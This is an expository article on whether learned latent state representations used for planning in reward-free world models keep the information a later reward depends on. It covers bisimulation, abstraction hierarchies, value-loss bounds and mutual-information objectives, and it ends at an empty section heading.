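# Does a state representation that is good enough for planning keep the reward? Abstraction, sufficiency and faithfulness to an objective

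## Agents that plan in a learned state space

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The reward stands in for the objective, which is what the agent's designer wants to achieve, and may capture it well or badly. When an agent works from camera images, a learned function called the encoder usually compresses each image into a shorter vector, the latent state, and the agent plans using these vectors. This compression is an abstraction because it treats some different situations as the same. In recent years, several research groups have trained encoders without a reward, using recordings of camera images and the agent's actions, and have specified the task only afterwards. The same recordings can then be used for many tasks, as long as the encoder has kept the details each task depends on.

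### Dynamics and reward

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s, a)$. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

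$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The agent's problem is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

An MDP specifies its transition probabilities and its reward separately. A robot arm obeys the same physics whether its owner wants the cube on the left or on the right. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) built an agent around this separation. Its dynamics module had an encoder, a forward model that predicted the next latent state, an inverse model that predicted the action taken between two successive latent states, and a decoder that reconstructed the original state. The module learned from trajectories alone, usually generated by random actions, and they write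 that it "ignores tasks and rewards". They could then freeze the encoder and train a reward module, which consisted of a policy and a value function that took the latent state as input. When the reward changed but the dynamics did not, they had to retrain only the reward module.

This works if the frozen latent state contains whatever the new reward depends on. The decoder gave some assurance that it did, because a decoder cannot rebuild details that the latent state lacks.

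### From recordings to actions

More recent planners train without a decoder and, in their basic form, do not learn a reward. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describe closely related designs. LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict the latent state of a future observation rather than the observation itself. Both groups tested their planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent, a dot on a flat surface, must push a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation.

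Maes and colleagues start from 20,000 recorded episodes of Push-T, averaging about 196 steps, in which an expert pushes the block. The recordings contain images and actions but no rewards. The recorded behaviour need not be good, but it has to cover what can happen in the environment. The amount of data also matters. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own Push-T data from 18,500 trajectories to 200, the planner's success rate fell from 92% to 8%.

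Two networks then learn together. The encoder turns an image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$ of 192 numbers. The latent dynamics model, or predictor, takes $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ of the next latent state. On Push-T it also takes the two preceding latent states, since a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Training minimises

$$\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

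The squared distance is the prediction error. SIGReg, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, pushes the latent states in a batch, $Z$, towards a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. This is meant to prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every image nearly the same latent state and prediction becomes trivial. Neither term depends on a task.

DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen encoder, DINOv2, an image network pretrained on well over 100 million pictures. Only the predictor learns from the recordings. The latent state is also much larger, with 196 vectors of 384 numbers, one for each image patch. Image pretraining thus determines what DINO-WM's latent state contains, whereas in LeWorldModel the two-term loss does.

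The task arrives after all this, as a picture. The user supplies an image $o_g$ of the wanted outcome, and the encoder turns it into a goal latent $z_g$. To judge a candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the planner encodes the present image and applies the predictor once per action, feeding each predicted latent state back in. The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between where it ends and the goal:

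$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2.$$

A low cost corresponds to a high return in the MDP. Choosing actions this way for a task first stated at test time, without further training, is called zero-shot planning.

Both designs use the cross-entropy method to search for a good action sequence. The method draws a batch of random sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores each one with the predictor, keeps the best few, fits the distribution's mean and spread to those, and draws again. Maes and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round and keep 30, for up to 30 rounds, so the predictor may evaluate 9,000 sequences before the agent moves. The search can settle on a plan that is only locally best, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

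Predictions become less accurate as the imagined sequence gets longer. Receding-horizon control limits the effect of these errors by having the agent plan a short way ahead, carry out some or all of the plan, then take a new image and replan. In LeWorldModel, a plan covers five predictor steps, or 25 environment steps, and the agent executes all of it before replanning. In a task that requires the agent to pass through a door in a wall, DINO-WM succeeded in 74% of trials when it executed its first plan without correction and in 96% when it replanned.

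*EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes a goal image as a restrictive target, since many tasks are easier to put into words. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gives its planner no goal image. Instead, it fits a reward head, a function that estimates reward from latent states, before deployment and then freezes both the head and the encoder. Such a head learns from reward data, but it can use only the information that the encoder keeps in the latent states.

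### How well the planners do

In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) compared several of these systems on Push-T, navigation between two rooms, a two-joint arm that must reach a target pose, and a robot arm that moves a cube. On average, LeWorldModel succeeded in 85.8% of trials and DINO-WM in 84.8%. Their own variant, which predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions directly instead of one step at a time, reached 90.5%. When they repeated the tests of LeWorldModel and the new variant over seven random seeds, both averages fell by more than four points, to 81.2% and 85.7%, so the one-point gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM means little.

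Those tests place the goal 25 steps away. In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the distance, running 50 trials at each setting and allowing more actions for farther goals. They also tested their own planner, HIJP, which replaces the search with an inverse model, a network that outputs an action directly from the current and goal latent states. The success rates on Push-T were as follows.

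| Steps from start to goal | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 78% | 88% | 58% | 12% |
| DINO-WM | 98% | 74% | 56% | 28% |
| HIJP | 90% | 80% | 66% | 42% |

All three do badly on the farthest goals. Planning is harder still on real robots. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested planning on a Franka arm from a single goal image, with no fine-tuning on the test setting. Over 30 episodes per task, the one-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 50% of attempts, held it in the air to the end in 24%, and completed a pick-and-place task in 10%.

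In the simulated tests, the goal is always a physical arrangement, defined by the agent's location, the arm's pose or the block's orientation. Positions also affect what moves next, so training on prediction favours an encoder that keeps them. High success rates on these tasks are good evidence that the latent state holds positions in a form the planner can use. They are much weaker evidence that it keeps the information needed for a reward that depends on something else.

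### What the latent state has to hold

A designer can require three different things of a latent state. The first is that the latent state and the action are enough to predict the next latent state, which makes the encoder dynamics-preserving. The second is that the latent state contains enough information to tell which action leads towards a goal. The third is that it separates good outcomes from bad ones, so that some function of the latent state gives the reward. The encoder is then reward-preserving for that particular reward.

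Reward-free planners usually rely on a single latent vector. *FIRM-WM* (2026) points out that this vector has to be used both to predict the effects of actions and to compare states with the goal. Predicting well does not ensure that the comparison will be good. According to *Representation World Model* (2026), a representation learned through prediction may keep factors irrelevant to behaviour and may not produce distances suited to search.

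Du and colleagues train HIJP's encoder on next-latent prediction, SIGReg and the inverse model's errors in predicting recorded actions. When they stopped those errors from adjusting how the encoder represented the goal image, average success on three tasks fell from 82.5% to 78.5%, so the action signal had made the goal latent slightly more useful. When they kept HIJP's encoder but went back to cross-entropy search in place of the inverse model, success was 69.3%, close to LeWorldModel's average of 69.8% on the same tasks. The search, which relies on distance to the goal, did not benefit from the action signal.

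Zhou and colleagues tested how planning changes when an encoder drops detail. DINOv2 can output a single summary vector for an image as well as one vector per patch, and they trained a planner on each. In a maze, the planner using the summary vector succeeded 96% of the time, against 98% for the one using patch vectors. On Push-T the rates were 44% and 90%, a gap they attribute to missing spatial detail. Testing only on the maze would not have shown how much that detail matters on Push-T.

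A stable latent state is not necessarily useful. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) masked large parts of video clips before passing them to several frozen encoders. VideoPrism's features for the masked clips had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with its features for the intact clips, but a classifier using the masked-clip features identified the action correctly only 2.7% of the time. In a simulated manipulation task that paired each encoder with the same predictor and planner, only the encoders pretrained by latent prediction came close to complete success.

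One remedy is to train the encoder on the reward from the start, as many earlier systems do. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) explains that reward prediction encourages the latent state to retain what matters for reward and control, but requires reward labels and ties the encoder to the training tasks. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) notes that models shaped by one fixed reward adapt poorly when the objective changes, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds that they may lose information needed for transfer to other tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2, which normally shapes its latent state with reward signals, on their reward-free recordings. It failed every trial in the four tasks that they scored by success rate, which they attribute to the missing reward. The comparison is hardly fair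 to TD-MPC2, since its design assumes a reward signal, but the result suggests that its latent state normally depends heavily on that signal.

Reward-free training has the opposite weakness. The encoder learns without the reward, so nothing guarantees that it keeps the information the reward depends on. For example, the Push-T surface could have a lamp beside it that the agent can switch on and off, but that has no effect on how anything moves. An encoder might give the same latent state to scenes that differ only in whether the lamp is on. Its prediction error could be as low as that of an encoder that kept the lamp, because the positions of the agent and the block would still be enough to predict their next positions. If a user then supplies a goal image that differs from the current scene only in that the lamp is off, the goal and the current scene have the same latent state. Doing nothing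 therefore has zero planning cost, and the planner leaves the lamp on.

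## When a state representation that preserves dynamics also preserves reward

The encoder that drops the lamp preserves the dynamics but not the reward for a user who wants the lamp off. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) state a separate formal condition for each property, where the encoder $\phi$ maps a state $s$ to a latent state $z = \phi(s)$.

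### The two conditions

The encoder is dynamics-preserving if some distribution $P_z$ satisfies

$$p(z' \mid s, a) = P_z(z' \mid \phi(s), a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, z'.$$

The left side is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a state with latent state $z'$. The condition means that if you know the current latent state and the action, also knowing the full state doesn't improve this prediction. A weaker version requires this only for the expected next latent state, which is what a predictor estimates when trained with squared error. The two versions are equivalent when the environment is deterministic.

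The encoder is reward-preserving if some function $R_z$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a] = R_z(\phi(s), a) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Both conditions are about what the latent state contains. They do not guarantee that training will find $P_z$ or $R_z$.

An encoder that gives every state the same latent state $c$ satisfies the first condition, on dynamics, perfectly, because the next latent state is $c$ with probability 1 whatever the agent does. It fails the second condition, on reward, if any two states differ in reward under the same action. A representation can therefore preserve dynamics without preserving reward. Ni and colleagues call the first condition trivial on its own for this reason, and they pair it with the second.

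Preventing collapse would rule out the constant encoder, but it would not solve the problem. The encoder that omits the lamp has not collapsed, because it still has a separate latent state for every arrangement of the agent and the block.

A representation can also preserve the reward without preserving the dynamics. Suppose a robot in a corridor of five cells earns 1 in the last cell and 0 elsewhere. An encoder that records only whether the robot is in the last cell gives the reward exactly. But it merges the other four cells, and a step to the right reaches the last cell only from the fourth. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example in which neither the dynamics nor the reward is preserved. It merges two states that an agent reaches by different actions from the same starting point. The next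 action then leads to one successor with reward 0 or another with reward 1, depending on the previous action. No MDP built on the merged states can reproduce this dependence.

In one case, a dynamics-preserving encoder must keep the reward. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the latent state is enough to compute $Q^*$ for every action, through some function $Q(z,a)$. Ni and colleagues rearrange the equation to get

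$$R_z(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim P_z(\cdot \mid z,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big].$$

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the latent state and the action, so the reward does too. Conversely, an encoder that preserves both the dynamics and the reward also preserves $Q^*$. A dynamics-preserving encoder therefore loses the reward exactly when it loses the optimal values. This is little help in reward-free planning, because the encoder is trained before $Q^*$ is defined.

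### Which rewards survive merging

Whether a particular reward survives depends only on which states the encoder merges. A reward $R(s)$ that depends on the state alone survives exactly when it is constant on every set of merged states. If it survives, then $R(s) = g(\phi(s))$ for some function $g$, so merged states have equal rewards because they share a latent state. Conversely, if the reward is constant on every set of merged states, $g$ can return that constant. For a reward that also depends on the action, the same must hold for each action.

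An encoder therefore preserves every state reward if and only if it merges no states. Suppose it merges two different states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The reward that is 1 in $s_1$ and 0 everywhere else differs between them, so the latent state cannot determine it. Such rewards are common, since they describe the task of reaching a particular state. If the encoder merges no states, the latent state identifies the original state, and any reward can be looked up from it.

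A reward on $n$ states is a list of $n$ numbers. An encoder with $k$ latent states preserves the reward only if all the states it merges have the same reward, which leaves only $k$ numbers to choose freely. If $k$ is smaller than $n$, the encoder will almost surely not preserve a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The rewards people want are far from random, so merging states can be harmless in practice, but that depends on facts about those rewards that can't be learned from the dynamics.

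The size of the unavoidable error is easy to work out. Suppose two merged states differ in reward by $D$. Any function of the latent state gives both the same number $x$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$|R(s_1) - x| + |R(s_2) - x| \ge |R(s_1) - R(s_2)| = D.$$

At least one of the two errors is therefore $D/2$ or more. Choosing the midpoint makes both exactly $D/2$. More reward data or a larger reward head cannot lower this bound while the encoder stays frozen.

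A head trained to minimise squared error learns the average reward of the merged states, weighted by how often each occurs in its data. This average is usually not the midpoint. If one of the states is rare, the average lies close to the reward of the common one, and nearly all the error is on the rare state.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats a deep network's latent features as a state abstraction in this sense. These features are vectors of real numbers, and two different images seldom get exactly the same vector, so the bound holds only in a weaker form. If the latent states of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the reward head's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then its two outputs differ by at most $L\delta$, and the larger error is at least $(D - L\delta)/2$. A steeper reward head can lower this bound, but it also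 magnifies any noise in the latent state and any error in the predicted one, so two states with different vectors can still be indistinguishable in practice.

### A robot and a flag

A small example shows how much reward such a merge can lose. At each step, a robot in one of two cells, L and R, chooses to stay or move to the other. Each episode has a fixed flag that indicates whether R is clear or occupied. The reward for a step that ends in R is +1 if R is clear and −1 if it is occupied, and the reward for a step that ends in L is 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

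An encoder that keeps the robot's position and drops the flag preserves the dynamics with zero prediction error, because the action determines the next position. Its latent states for the two cells can be arbitrarily far apart, so it has not collapsed. But it merges states whose rewards for going to R differ by 2.

Suppose R is clear in 90% of episodes. A robot that sees the full state goes to R when it is clear and to L when it is not, for an average return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. A robot that knows only its position has to behave the same way in both kinds of episode. Its best policy is to always go to R, for an average return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$.

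Dropping the flag lowers the average return by one point out of nine, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slightly weaker planner. The two robots earn the same in nine episodes out of ten, so the whole loss comes from the tenth, where the robot without the flag spends the episode in an occupied cell and earns −10 while the other earns 0. A reward head fitted to data from R would estimate +0.8 for being in that cell, which is off by 0.2 in clear episodes and by 1.8 in occupied ones.

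If R is clear in only half the episodes, a robot that sees the full state earns 5 on average. The position-only robot earns 0, because going to R gains as much in one half as it loses in the other, and staying in L earns nothing. In general, if R is clear with probability $p$, dropping the flag lowers the average reward by $10 \min(p, 1-p)$. The encoder and its prediction error are the same for every $p$, so the prediction error can't be used to work out how much reward is lost by dropping the flag.

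These figures are for a robot that does not observe its reward while acting, which Ni and colleagues also assume. If the robot could observe and remember its reward, it could try R once and leave after a −1, and its average at 90% would be 8.9. But it would then be acting on the flag, which it would have inferred from the reward.

### Exact bisimulation

The standard way to merge states without losing either dynamics or reward is bisimulation. It divides the states into blocks such that any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same block satisfy

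$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{u \in B} p(u \mid s,a) = \sum_{u \in B} p(u \mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every block $B$. The two states pay the same, and they have the same chance of moving into each block, though not necessarily to the same state within it. An encoder whose sets of merged states are the blocks of a bisimulation meets both of the earlier conditions, and any encoder that meets both has sets of this kind.

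Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds the coarsest such division, the one that merges the most states. It first puts two states in the same block if they have the same reward under every action. It then looks for a block $C$ whose states differ in their chance of entering some block $B$ under some action, and splits $C$ so that states with different chances are in different blocks. It repeats this until no block needs splitting. Dean and Givan prove that two states separated by a split can never share a block in the coarsest division, so every split is necessary and the result is unique. An optimal policy for the reduced MDP, which has one state per block, is also optimal for the original.

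They illustrate it with an MDP whose eight states are the combinations of three true-or-false variables, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The reward is 1 when $A$ is true and 0 otherwise. Whether $A$ will be true next depends on $A$ and, if $A$ is false, on $B$. The algorithm starts with two blocks, $A$ true and $A$ false, splits the second according to $B$, and stops with three blocks. $C$ has dynamics of its own, but neither the reward nor the future of $A$ depends on it, so the final blocks do not depend on it either. If the reward had depended on $C$ instead, the abstraction would have dropped $A$, because $C$'s next value depends only on $B$ and $C$.

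Dean and Givan note that the initial blocks come from the reward, or from the goal in a planning problem, and that the dynamics determine the distinctions that follow. With no reward, all states begin in a single block. Under every action, each state stays in that block with probability 1, so the algorithm stops without splitting it and the result is the constant encoder. The dynamics can carry a distinction backwards, from the states where it matters to the states that lead there, but they cannot create the first one. If a reward-free encoder does separate states, some other part of its training must be the cause.

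In the robot example, states with the same flag give the same reward for each action and lead to equivalent states, wherever the robot stands. The coarsest bisimulation therefore keeps the flag and drops the position, the opposite of the encoder above. It can drop the position because the robot can reach either cell in one step. With a longer corridor, the bisimulation would have to keep the position as well.

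Bisimulation requires exact equality, so two states whose rewards differ by a thousandth are not bisimilar. Researchers have therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with distances that measure how far two states are from being bisimilar.

### From the whole model to the best action

An agent that only has to act well in one task can merge more states than bisimulation allows. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered five kinds of abstraction, from those that keep the whole model to those that keep only the best action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises what each kind guarantees. Some guarantees concern planning on the merged states, and others concern Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

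| Merged states must share | Planning on merged states | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of entering each merged set | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
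| The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

An abstraction that fits one row of the table also fits every row below it. The first row is bisimulation, and the third is the $Q^*$ condition from Ni and colleagues' theorem.

The last row lists a failure because planning may not find the best policy, even though merged states that share a best action allow a policy that takes it everywhere. Suppose two merged states have the same best action, but one has a value of 10 and the other has a value of 0. In an earlier state, the agent can choose which of them to enter. A planner that works with the merged states gives both the same value, so it may choose the worse one.

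Walsh and colleagues built a grid world that separates the last three kinds. Each state has an X coordinate, a Y coordinate, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that grows with the colour's number, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither brings the agent closer to its goal. Keeping the optimal value of every action requires X, Y and the colour, because the value of advancing the colour depends on the colour. Keeping the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Keeping just the best action requires only X, but planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the full problem.

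The abstraction that keeps X and Y is therefore sufficient for the best behaviour but does not preserve reward, because it does not determine the penalty for advancing the colour. This does no harm in this task because a good agent never takes that action. If the user later asks for a particular colour, the abstraction is useless. Abstractions further down the table depend more on the task that defined them.

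### When merged states are only nearly alike

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, measures the damage done by an abstraction as its value loss. This is the gap between the value of the best policy on the original states and the value of the best policy that treats merged states alike. Suppose the abstraction merges two states only if their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The value loss is then at most

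$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, this comes to $200\varepsilon$. Keeping the guaranteed loss below 1 thus requires optimal values that agree to within 0.005, in a problem where they can be as large as 10. The bound is reassuring about very small differences and uninformative about moderate ones. In the robot example, the optimal value of going to R is 10 if R is clear and −1 if it is occupied. An $\varepsilon$ of 11 gives a bound of 2,200, while no policy there can lose more than 20.

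Approximate merging can also fail to divide the states into separate sets, because one state may be within $\varepsilon$ of a second and the second within $\varepsilon$ of a third, while the first and third are almost $2\varepsilon$ apart. Abel lists a variant that avoids this by rounding the optimal values up to multiples of a step $d$ and merging states whose rounded values match for every action. Its bound has the same form, with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

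For an encoder that preserves the dynamics exactly and loses only some of the reward, a more direct bound is available. Let $D$ be the largest difference in reward between any two merged states under the same action. Replace the true reward on each merged set, for each action, by the midpoint of its range. No reward changes by more than $D/2$, so the value of any policy changes by at most $D/2$ per step, or $D/(2(1-\gamma))$ in total. The new reward is constant on merged sets, so an agent can plan for it perfectly from the latent state. The true value of the resulting policy can fall short of the optimum by one such change in the value of the optimal policy and one in its own, so that it loses at most

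$$\frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the robot, $D$ is 2 and the bound is 20, while the actual loss in the worst episodes is 10. The loss shrinks in proportion to $D$, so dropping the flag would hardly matter if the reward in the occupied cell were 0.99 instead of −1. But $D$ depends on the reward, so its size can't be determined when an encoder is trained without the reward.

### Faithful to one reward, to a family, or to every reward

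Some researchers call an abstraction "faithful" if it keeps what it should, but they differ on what that is. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) studies generalized planning, the search for one strategy that solves a whole class of problems. Its definition has two conditions. First, if a state has a transition to some next state, every state merged with it must have a transition to an equivalent next state. Second, no goal state may be merged with a non-goal state. The first condition is looser than the bisimulation above because it ignores which action causes each transition, but together, the two conditions still ensure that merged states are the same number of steps from the goal.

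In one problem from Drexler and colleagues, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. The goal is to have every ball in B, so only the number of balls still in A matters, not which ones they are. For $n$ balls, the faithful abstraction has $6n$ states, while the original has more than $2^n$. With twenty balls, that is 120 states instead of more than a million. But if the user wanted only the third ball in B, this abstraction would merge states that satisfy the goal with states that do not. Drexler and colleagues avoid such errors by including the goal in the state before deciding which states are equivalent, so a different goal produces a different abstraction.

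Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define faithfulness without a goal. They consider environments with no randomness, where a function $f$ gives the next state. Let $\rho$ be the map from the true state to the latent state, by way of the images the agent sees, and let $\hat{f}$ be the learned latent dynamics model. The model is faithful if

$$\hat{f}(\rho(s), a) = \rho(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

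and if $\rho$ is injective, meaning that no two states share a latent state. The equation is the dynamics condition again, and a constant encoder satisfies it. The second requirement rules out the constant encoder and every other merge. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider contrast their definition with earlier ones that allow information to be lost, and in their experiments none of the models they tested met it.

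The two definitions can disagree about the same encoder. In the robot example, the position-only encoder is faithful in Drexler and colleagues' sense if the goal is to stand in R, but not if the goal is to stand in R while R is clear. By Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, it is unfaithful in both cases because it merges the two values of the flag. Drexler and colleagues' definition concerns one objective, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's covers every objective that could be stated in terms of the true state. As the argument about merging showed, covering them all requires an injective encoder.

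Injectivity is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it applies to states and not to images. An encoder may still discard shadows, camera noise and anything else outside the state. The state of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's simulated pendulum is three numbers, and an injective encoder could in principle reduce a series of images to just those. But the guarantee covers only the listed state variables. If a simulator's designer leaves the lamp beside the table out of the state, an encoder that drops the lamp can preserve the whole state and still fail a user who wants the lamp off.

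An encoder may need to preserve more than one reward but not every possible reward, such as the rewards for all the tasks a household robot might plausibly receive. It is faithful to such a family if it never merges two states that differ in any of the family's rewards. To extend Dean and Givan's algorithm to this case, only the first step has to change, so that it groups two states together only if they agree on every reward in the family. The result is the coarsest abstraction that preserves the dynamics and all of those rewards. If the family consists of all weighted sums of a few fixed features, it is enough to keep the features.

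The problem is then how to choose the family. Vereecken and colleagues build theirs from "outcomes", features of the environment that matter for reward but are not specific to one task. The designer has to know in advance which features these are. Walsh and colleagues instead infer them from a sample of tasks. Their algorithm solves each task, finds the variables that matter in it, and keeps every variable that mattered at least once, so it drops the lamp if the lamp plays no part in any sampled task. Their guarantees assume a large sample, and they acknowledge that the selected variables may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare.

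## What forward, inverse and state-only training signals keep

Dean and Givan's algorithm first distinguishes states by their reward. An encoder trained without a reward has to use the recordings to distinguish states, usually by which state comes next or which action led there. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked which of these signals guarantee an encoder good enough for a reward nobody has specified yet.

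They write each signal as a mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and it is zero when the two variables are independent.

### Three objectives

The forward objective relates the present latent state and action to the next latent state:

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t).$$

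This is the entropy of the next latent state, $H(Z_{t+1})$, minus the uncertainty that remains after prediction, $H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$. The second term is small when the next latent state is easy to predict. A constant encoder makes both terms zero, so its score is zero. An encoder with the highest possible score must keep everything in the state that helps to predict the next state. It may drop details that carry no information about the future, such as camera noise that differs in every frame.

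The state-only objective leaves out the action:

$$J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t).$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps, which is 1 in the examples below. A representation that perfectly maximizes the objective must keep whatever is predictable without knowing the agent's actions, but it may merge two states that differ only in what each action does.

The inverse objective concerns the action that connects two latent states:

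$$J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t) = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+k}).$$

In practice, researchers train an inverse model. A representation that perfectly maximizes the training objective must keep enough information to identify the action, but it may drop anything the agent cannot influence.

The robot with two cells and a flag shows how much these objectives differ. Suppose the recorded actions are random and cell R is clear in half the episodes, so the flag and the position each carry one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The scores in bits are as follows.

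| The encoder keeps | Forward | State-only | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and flag | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Position only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flag only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inverse objective gives the same score with or without the flag, because the change of position already identifies the action. The state-only objective gives the same score with or without the position, because random actions make the next position unpredictable from the current one. Only the forward objective requires both. The flag stays the same throughout an episode, so the current flag predicts the next one perfectly. Keeping it adds one bit to $H(Z_{t+1})$ without adding to the uncertainty that remains after prediction.

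The size of this incentive depends on how often the flag varies. If R is clear in 90% of episodes, keeping the flag adds 0.47 bits, and if R is clear in 99%, it adds only 0.08. The robot still loses ten points in each occupied episode if its encoder drops the flag. A perfect maximizer keeps the flag in every case, but a network with limited capacity may drop a rare distinction that greatly affects the reward before a common one that doesn't affect it.

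### The forward guarantee and its limits

Rakelly and colleagues call an encoder sufficient for a set of rewards if it merges two states only when each action has the same optimal value in both states under every reward in the set. This is the $Q^*$ condition from the previous section. An objective is sufficient only if every encoder that maximizes it is sufficient.

The analysis assumes that the recordings cover every state, that the networks can represent the relevant probabilities exactly, and that training finds a true maximum. It also assumes that the encoder's input reveals the full state and that the reward depends only on the state. An objective that fails under these ideal conditions offers no guarantee under worse ones, and one that passes may still fail in practice.

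Under these assumptions, the forward objective is sufficient for every reward. If a representation maximizes this objective, its latent state and the action are together as informative about the next state as the full state and the action. The rewards that follow depend on the present only through the next state, so the latent state and the action are just as informative about the future return. An action's value is its expected return, so states that the representation merges must have equal values for every action.

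The guarantee does not cover the position-only encoder, which predicts its next latent state perfectly but loses the reward, because that encoder does not maximize the forward objective, as the table shows. The prediction error used to train a latent dynamics model corresponds only to $H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$. The guarantee also depends on $H(Z_{t+1})$, the term that favors keeping the flag, so low prediction error alone is not enough.

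The forward objective also keeps much information that most tasks never use. For example, a car's encoder would have to represent every predictable object in view, including those far from the road. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would suffice for every task, but leave the question open.

The restriction to rewards that depend on the state alone is necessary. Suppose a light is on or off with equal probability, independently at each step. Pressing a button earns +1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off, while waiting earns 0. An agent that sees the light can press only when it is on and average 0.5 per step, while an agent that cannot see it averages 0 whatever it does. The current light does not help predict the next state, so a representation that perfectly maximizes the forward objective may drop it. If the reward depended only on whether the light was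 on, dropping it would do no harm, because no action could change that reward.

### Two counterexamples

The state-only objective fails in an MDP with four states. In $s_0$, one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. In $s_3$, the same two actions have swapped outcomes. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, the agent returns to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ carries a reward, so the agent must take different actions in $s_0$ and $s_3$.

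Under random actions, $s_0$ and $s_3$ have the same chances of leading to each next state. An encoder that keeps all four states separate has 2 bits of entropy, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains about the next state, so its score is 1 bit. Merging $s_0$ and $s_3$ lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.5, so the score is still 1 bit and the objective gives no reason to prefer either encoder. Rakelly and colleagues computed the best policy for each encoder and found a return of 1.0 with all four states and 0.5 with the merged states.

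The inverse objective fails in a similar MDP. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022) presents it as a car approaching a traffic light. The car can stop or go, and the reward for its choice depends on the colour of the light. An encoder that merges the red-light and green-light states in front of the junction still achieves the highest possible score, because the action is easy to identify from the states before and after it. But a policy that uses this encoder can't depend on the colour of the light, so the best one again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

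Requiring the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well does not separate the two merged states, because their immediate rewards are the same. They differ in which states each action leads to, and the rewards differ only in those later states. Ni and colleagues' guarantee for the optimal values also requires predicting the next state, which is a stronger condition than identifying the action that connects two states.

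### The falling-fruit experiments

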